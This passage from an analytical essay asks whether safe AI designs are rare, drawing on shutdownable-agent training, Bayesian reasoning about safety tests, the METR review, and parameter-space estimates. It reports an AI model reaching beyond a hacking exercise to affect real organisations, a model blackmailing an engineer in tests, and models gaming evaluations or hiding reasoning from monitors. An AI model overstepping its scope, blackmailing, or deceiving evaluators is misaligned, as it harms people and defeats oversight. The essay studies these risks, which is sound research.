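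To train such agents, developers reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a trajectory length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. If a first choice earned 1 and a repeat earned 10% less, choosing the same length twice would earn 1.9, compared with 2 for choosing each length once. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best to choose at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) reports that simple agents in grid worlds learned to choose lengths at random while still pursuing their goals effectively.

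Cullen and colleagues extended the test to neural networks that collect coins in grid worlds and to four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Neutrality is 0 for an agent that always picks the same length and 1 for one that picks each of two lengths half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available score that the agent achieves, given the length it chose.

| | Ordinary training | POST training |
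|---|---|---|
| Coin collectors: neutrality | 0 | 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Coin collectors: usefulness | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Language models: neutrality | 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.65 to 0.88 |
| Language models: usefulness | almost 1 | 0.99 or more |

The training had a more modest effect on how often models accepted a loss to influence shutdown. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the answer options had partly produced their earlier results for language models, and they reran the experiments. In the new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, models accepted the loss 5 to 20 percentage points less often after POST training than after ordinary training. The reduction was 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown would have gained the models little. Training models to randomise between lengths therefore carried over to some extent to the behaviour that matters for shutdown.

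The design also has a drawback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the usefulness score ignores what the agent loses by choosing a short life. If an agent could collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one, it would count as perfectly useful even if it picked each length half the time and averaged only 50.5 coins. Thornley replies that in deployment an agent can rarely fix its lifespan for certain, so it would not choose between lengths at random. It would act roughly like a person who was sure they couldn't affect their chance of dying at any moment. But it still would not give up anything to stay in operation when its owner would have liked it to.

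POST removes only self-preservation from Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST would allow shutdown even if it preferred, among lives of equal length, those with more paperclips. But such an agent would have the usual reasons to gather resources while it was running, so people would still have to notice the danger and press the shutdown button in time.

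### What an exception proves

One working example of any of these designs would refute the claim that all capable agents resist shutdown or gather resources but, like Gallow's counterexamples, it would not affect a claim about most agents.

A counterexample would show that a safe design is possible, but this is of little use unless the design is also capable. A program that halts as soon as it starts is safe but useless. The evidence for designs that are both safe and useful comes mainly from grid worlds and from language models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns. We can't infer from this evidence how much capability the same designs would lose on hard real-world tasks.

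A rare design could still be enough, since developers need to find only one that works and can then copy it. Thorstad's related "threat durability" objection to the power-seeking theorems is that the threat they describe does not survive feasible technical solutions. The theorems give no reason to think such solutions are infeasible. But a proof that a design could exist does not show whether training can produce it or whether companies will accept its costs, and feasibility depends on both.

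A safe design also has to stay safe when the agent learns more, changes itself or builds other agents. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of POST concedes that POST gives no guarantee about new agents, since a POST agent would build them if doing so looked worthwhile at every trajectory length. The defender replies that the easiest agents to build are exact copies, which would be neutral too, and that a POST agent would give up nothing to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice. The 2026 tests gave the models no opportunity to build other agents, so this reply remains untested.

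## What would establish that safe designs are rare

"Safe designs are rare" can mean at least five different claims. Some are alarming, but others are nearly harmless because developers need only one good design. Inferring each claim from the one before it requires a further premise.

| Claim | Premise needed to reach the next claim |
|---|---|
| Safe designs are a small share of all possible designs. | Training does little to favour safe designs. |
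| Safe systems are a small share of what training yields. | Unsafe systems pass the tests nearly as often as safe ones. |
| Safe systems are a small share of what passes the tests. | Developers have no better method than to train, test and pick. |
| Safe designs are hard to find. | Whatever makes them hard to find also makes them easy to lose. |
| Safe designs have mostly unsafe neighbours, so small changes ruin them. | |

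Any of these premises can be false. Most sequences of piano keys aren't tunes, but most of the sequences that pianists play are. Few people could land an airliner, but nearly everyone who passes an airline's tests can. Edible mushrooms would be easy to buy even if only one in ten of the wild mushrooms that passed a beginner's inspection were edible. An oasis may be as hard to find as a padlock's combination, but a traveller in the middle of the oasis can take a few steps in any direction without leaving it, whereas changing one digit of the combination makes it wrong.

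Counts of goals and designs bear directly only on the first claim. A developer's difficulties come from the other four.

### Thirty bits of selection

Suppose one in a billion possible designs is safe. Picking out a safe one takes about 30 bits of selection, or the answers to 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because each answer halves the number of candidates and 2^30 is about 1.07 billion.

Even when safe designs are equally rare, the work of finding one depends on what developers can test. Imagine a machine with 30 on/off switches that is safe in only one combination. If developers learn only whether the whole combination is right, finding it takes about half a billion attempts on average. If a lamp next to each switch lights up when that switch is right, finding it takes at most 30 flips.

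Engineers routinely find arrangements far rarer than one in a billion. If an aircraft had only 100 parts, each with one correct position, there would be about 9 × 10^157 ways to arrange them, and identifying the right one would take 525 bits. Mechanics find it by following a manual, and the people who wrote the manual had a theory of flight, tests of single components, and investigations of crashes that often identified the part at fault. A share of one in a billion is therefore no evidence that safe designs are hard to find, unless AI developers lack feedback of this kind.

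In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it chose to, and he wants its motivations to be good enough even there. Aircraft designers could lose a prototype and build another, but developers who put a powerful system in a dangerous situation to see what it does may not get a second attempt. They can build imitations of such situations, but these are informative only if the system behaves in them as it would in the real ones.

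### What passing a test is worth

Suppose that training yields one safe system for every 1,000 unsafe ones, and that developers have a test which every safe system passes and only 1% of unsafe ones do. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is safe once it has passed:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

If safe systems always pass a test and unsafe ones pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 1/0.01 = 100, raising them from 1:1,000 to 1:10. Passing a second, independent test that is just as good raises them to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. But if unsafe systems also always pass, the multiplier is 1, and the odds stay at 1:1,000 however many such tests the developers run. So a few tests can overcome a low starting share of safe designs, but only if they can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

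Independence between the two tests is a strong assumption. Of the 1,000 unsafe systems, ten pass the first test. If five of those passed because they recognise when someone is testing them, they will pass the second test too, and the odds that a system passing both tests is safe will be about 1 to 5 instead of 10 to 1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

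At these odds, even developers with a perfect test would have to train about 1,000 systems to expect one safe one, and ten attempts would have only a 1% chance of producing any. In practice, developers who see a failure change the training and try again. This is a much faster way to search, but it can make the test less reliable. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios built like their tests, the models misbehaved less on the tests but no less on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. If such training raised the pass rate of unsafe systems from 1% to 50%, a pass would only double the odds, to 1 to 500. Developers therefore have to keep some tests out of the training, and repeatedly using those tests to choose between training methods would weaken them too.

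Tests that rely on a model's written reasoning may be getting worse at distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. An unsafe system that can plan without writing its reasoning down is more likely to pass such tests. His team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which could tell apart two systems that write the same things, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

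### METR's review and the Mythos 5 tests

Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It gives several separate reasons for doubting that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Some concern what training is likely to produce, and draw on experience with earlier models, trials with adversarially designed training processes, and the particular processes used for the new models. Another is that the models did well in the company's alignment assessment. The reasons about training support the odds, before testing, that the models are free of such misalignment, and the assessment is supposed to raise those odds.

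In October, the evaluation group METR examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

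If unsafe systems would probably pass Anthropic's tests, passing them is only weak evidence that a system is safe. The odds that it is safe stay close to what they were before the tests, whether good or bad, so this is not evidence that safe systems are rare. The review does undermine one argument against rarity, that the models have been through many tests and have caused no catastrophe. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe will not cause one even if it is unsafe. The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions.

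One of the models in that report, Claude Mythos 5, had misbehaved in a separate test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

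These runs don't settle whether Mythos 5 is a safe design in the relevant sense, because going out of bounds in a hacking exercise isn't the same as seeking power. They do illustrate how easily a short test can miss a problem. If each run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five runs would see nothing wrong 31% of the time. The runs also show that testers can be mistaken about which inputs are dangerous, since the institute had set up a simulation and the model reached outside it.

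### Theorems and impossibility results

A theorem that uses a justified measure over designs could establish the first claim. To extend that result to the designs that training produces, someone would also have to prove an upper bound on K, the largest factor by which training multiplies the weight of any design. A useful bound is unlikely to be found, because K is enormous for neural networks.

An impossibility result would be stronger, since a proof that no agent can be both safe and capable would make counting designs unnecessary. Thornley's shutdown theorems come closest, but they apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, and he responded by designing an agent that violates one of them. Similarly, trisecting an arbitrary angle is impossible with a compass and an unmarked straightedge but possible once the straightedge has two marks on it. An impossibility result about AI would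 be convincing to the extent that any capable system must meet its conditions.

It would also have to show that the alignment tax is large. Developers could ignore an unavoidable loss of a tenth of a percentage point on long tasks, but companies under competitive pressure might refuse a loss of 40 points, however many safe designs there were.

### How much of parameter space a behaviour fills

Each possible neural network of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) asked how likely the random point where training starts is to already behave like a particular trained network. Their method starts at the trained network, moves away in many random directions, and measures how far it can go in each before the behaviour changes by more than a small amount. It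 uses these distances to estimate the size of the region around the network in which behaviour stays nearly the same.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at

1 / 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros, to one. They compare it to guessing a specific atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. In bits of selection it is about 1.2 billion, compared with 30 for the one-in-a-billion design. Ordinary training reached this network anyway.

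This is a good reason not to infer much from a tiny share of parameter space, but the number exaggerates how much selection training performs, because it is the probability of getting one network's behaviour almost exactly. A different training run would have given a slightly different language model that was just as useful, and the share of all such models must be larger. The estimate also leaves out exact copies elsewhere in the space. Reordering 1,000 interchangeable units in one layer, for instance, gives about 10^2,567 networks that compute the same thing, but counting them all would remove fewer than 3,000 of the 360 million zeros. Even after generous corrections, the chance that a random network predicts text well is too small for anyone ever to find one by random sampling.

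It is more useful to compare two kinds of network that training could plausibly produce. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters in the ordinary way, and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both classified their training images well, but the poisoned one did worse on new images and, by the end of training, filled a smaller region of parameter space. This fits the volume hypothesis: among the networks that fit the training data, training is more likely to find those in larger regions, and these tend to be simpler and generalise better. The hypothesis resembles Hubinger's point about simple functions.

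If the hypothesis held for safety, we could in principle compare the regions filled by safe and unsafe networks that do equally well in training. Suppose the safe ones fill 1 part in 10^1,000,000 of the space and the unsafe ones fill 1 part in 10^1,000,010. Both are extremely rare, but if the probability of training reaching a region were proportional to the region's size, the odds would be ten billion to one in favour of a safe network. If the two figures were swapped, the odds would be ten billion to one against it.

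Nobody can make this comparison yet, and it needs extreme precision. An error of one part in a million in Pythia's exponent would put the estimated region size off by 360 orders of magnitude. With high probability, the simplest version of the method underestimates the size by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved on it considerably but don't know how close their estimates are to the true sizes. The ranking of two networks can also change during training, and the poisoned classifier filled the larger region for much of it. Scherlis and Belrose also think the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which only region size and fit to the data matter, is probably false for real networks.

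Two of Scherlis and Belrose's ideas could still produce direct evidence. One is to measure the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would be almost exactly the probability that training produces it. The other is to use region size as a test. The poisoned classifier differed from the normal one by this measure even on clean training images, where the two behaved indistinguishably. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates might one day help to detect scheming. If unsafe systems that pass every behavioural test also filled noticeably smaller regions, developers could use region size to revise their estimate of the probability that a system is safe when further behavioural tests no longer changed it.

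### Repeating the training

A more direct way to find out what training yields is to run it many times from different random starting points and count the safe results. If none of 300 runs produced a safe system, we could be 95% confident that the method produces one less than 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs. This is feasible for small models but not for the largest ones. It also requires a reliable way to tell which systems are safe, as the tests do.

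Varying only the starting point would also leave out much of what developers can change. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. So good behaviour on the alignment examples doesn't determine what a model has learned from them, and developers have some control over what it learns. If one spec gave safe systems in every run and another gave none, the average would be 50%, which isn't the rate for either spec, and a developer who knew about the difference would use the first.

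Safe systems could be rare among the systems that present methods produce and still be easy to find, if better methods are easy to find. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a search for such methods by AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at its scores and tried again. Their best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each,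 came up with methods that did less well.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that fixes are hard to find. However, it covers failures that already have public benchmarks, which let the agents see whether a change worked. The agents would have had much less to go on if the failure had been a willingness to seize power that appeared only when there was a real chance to do so. A significant reduction in deception also falls short of a system that never deceives anyone when it matters.

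### Nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a separate argument for the fifth claim, about unsafe neighbours. It imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it gets more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty of 100 for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of controlled substances, and it begins researching a new one. They broaden the penalty to cover any machine that administers drugs by force, and it looks into paying people to do it. After a few more rounds, it goes back to taking out the rubbish and seems safe, until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

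Some made-up scores show why this happens. Say that heroin is worth 100 to the AI, cocaine 99, a new drug 98 and carrying out the rubbish 10. Subtracting 100 from heroin does nothing to the other scores, so the best remaining option is cocaine. In general, if the AI had the utility function U_i, the programmers replace it with

U_(i+1) = U_i + P_i

where P_i is the new penalty. A thousand harmful options that score above 10 will take a thousand penalties, or one penalty that describes them all correctly. The trouble isn't bad luck. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, a behaviour that needed banning was probably one that scored highly by the AI's own measure, and the options most like it will tend to score highly for the same reasons.

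Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The AI must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives, and the AI must lack a full and correct specification of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can ban the centre square and check that no other square plays the same role. The article adds that people behave similarly when a profitable practice becomes illegal, often settling on something that barely complies with the letter of the law.

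A commenter named Paul accepted most of this but doubted that it was a difficulty for AI in general. He saw it as a reason to reject the approach of having a machine maximise something explicit and patching the exceptions. He thought that approach looked doomed anyway and that sensible researchers would mostly work on others. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, even if their designers had a different architecture in mind.

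Paul's reading seems the safer one. The argument gives good reason to think that, among maximisers with a list of penalties, a design that looks safe will usually be very close to unsafe designs, and may become unsafe itself when it discovers new options. Whether this is true of language models depends on how much they resemble such maximisers. People can test the claim by checking whether, after a fix, the system turns to similar behaviour that serves the same goal in the same kind of situation, and does so more as it becomes more capable.

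Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit this prediction well. It almost entirely stopped blackmailing in situations like its training scenarios but still misbehaved in very different ones. An AI looking for the nearest unblocked strategy would have found some other form of leverage over the same engineer, whereas a model that had learned a narrow lesson would behave as Sonnet 4.5 did. The fix was inadequate under either explanation. But a model that learned too narrow a lesson needs broader training, while broader training would help with an AI determined to find unblocked strategies only if it changed what the AI was searching for.

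### How far alignment training generalises

Broader training did help in the same experiments. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were quite different from the tests, in which the model is an agent with tools and faces the dilemma itself. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations helped too, even though the tools were irrelevant to the user's request.

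The researchers tested variations of their method for making the advice conversations, which gives a little evidence about how small changes affect a good method. The full procedure reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. Leaving out a step in which Claude revised the users' questions made almost no difference, but misbehaviour was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution. The developers could tell only by measuring that the first change was harmless and the second lost nearly all of the benefit.

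Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because one set of methods can generalise well while many others don't, and the May results include both kinds. "Often" isn't a rate, and a rate would be hard to interpret because researchers discard the methods that fail. But the December statement does rule out the assumption that good behaviour in one setting will normally come with good behaviour in others. Without that assumption, passing a test is weaker evidence of how the system will act elsewhere.

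In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. On that view, safe systems are not rare among those developers release today, so the claim that they are rare needs a premise about what happens as capability grows. Another limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

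Thorstad expects a trend in the other direction. He discusses an agent that learned to cut down trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation when it was moved somewhere with fewer. He argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations, much as they do in people. This is plausible for mistakes that come from not knowing what the designers wanted, but less plausible for a system that knows and pursues something else. Experiments with weak systems can't show how common such systems will be.

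### Findings that would count against rarity

A blind trial could measure the chance that an unsafe system passes safety tests, which is the quantity that matters most in the Bayesian calculation. One team would make 300 systems unsafe in as many different ways as it could think of and mix them with ordinary ones. Another team would test them all without knowing which were which. If none of the 300 passed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar unsafe systems would pass, and an ordinary system's passing the same tests would then be substantial evidence that it was safe. However, systems that people make unsafe on purpose may be easier to catch than ones that become unsafe by accident, and Anthropic's report concludes from the company's experience with adversarially designed training only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

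Evidence that safe designs are not rare among the systems training produces would have to come from developers who didn't share methods. If several groups using different data and training techniques all produced systems that accepted correction in situations none of the groups had trained for, it would be hard to maintain that such systems are a lucky accident. The evidence would be stronger if the systems could have resisted successfully, or at least believed they could, and if the rate at which they accepted correction held steady or rose from one generation of models to the next.

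The key measure of whether safe designs are hard to find is how much effort it takes to fix a failure that nobody had a benchmark for. Each time a model misbehaves in an unexpected way, developers could record how long the fix took, whether it also worked on a larger model, and whether something similar came back. It would count against the claim if these failures became easier to fix over several generations of models. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, we should instead expect a growing list of patches that each last only until the next model.

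Fragility is the easiest of the five claims to test, because it requires only one system that seems safe. Researchers could change its parameters slightly, leave out parts of its training, or train it further for an unrelated purpose, and see how often the good behaviour survives. Random parameter changes would be the mildest test, since further training pushes a network in a particular direction and may undo behaviour that random noise would leave intact. Kutasov and colleagues report one encouraging result from a more demanding test. They found that the improvements from training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs persisted through later reinforcement learning.
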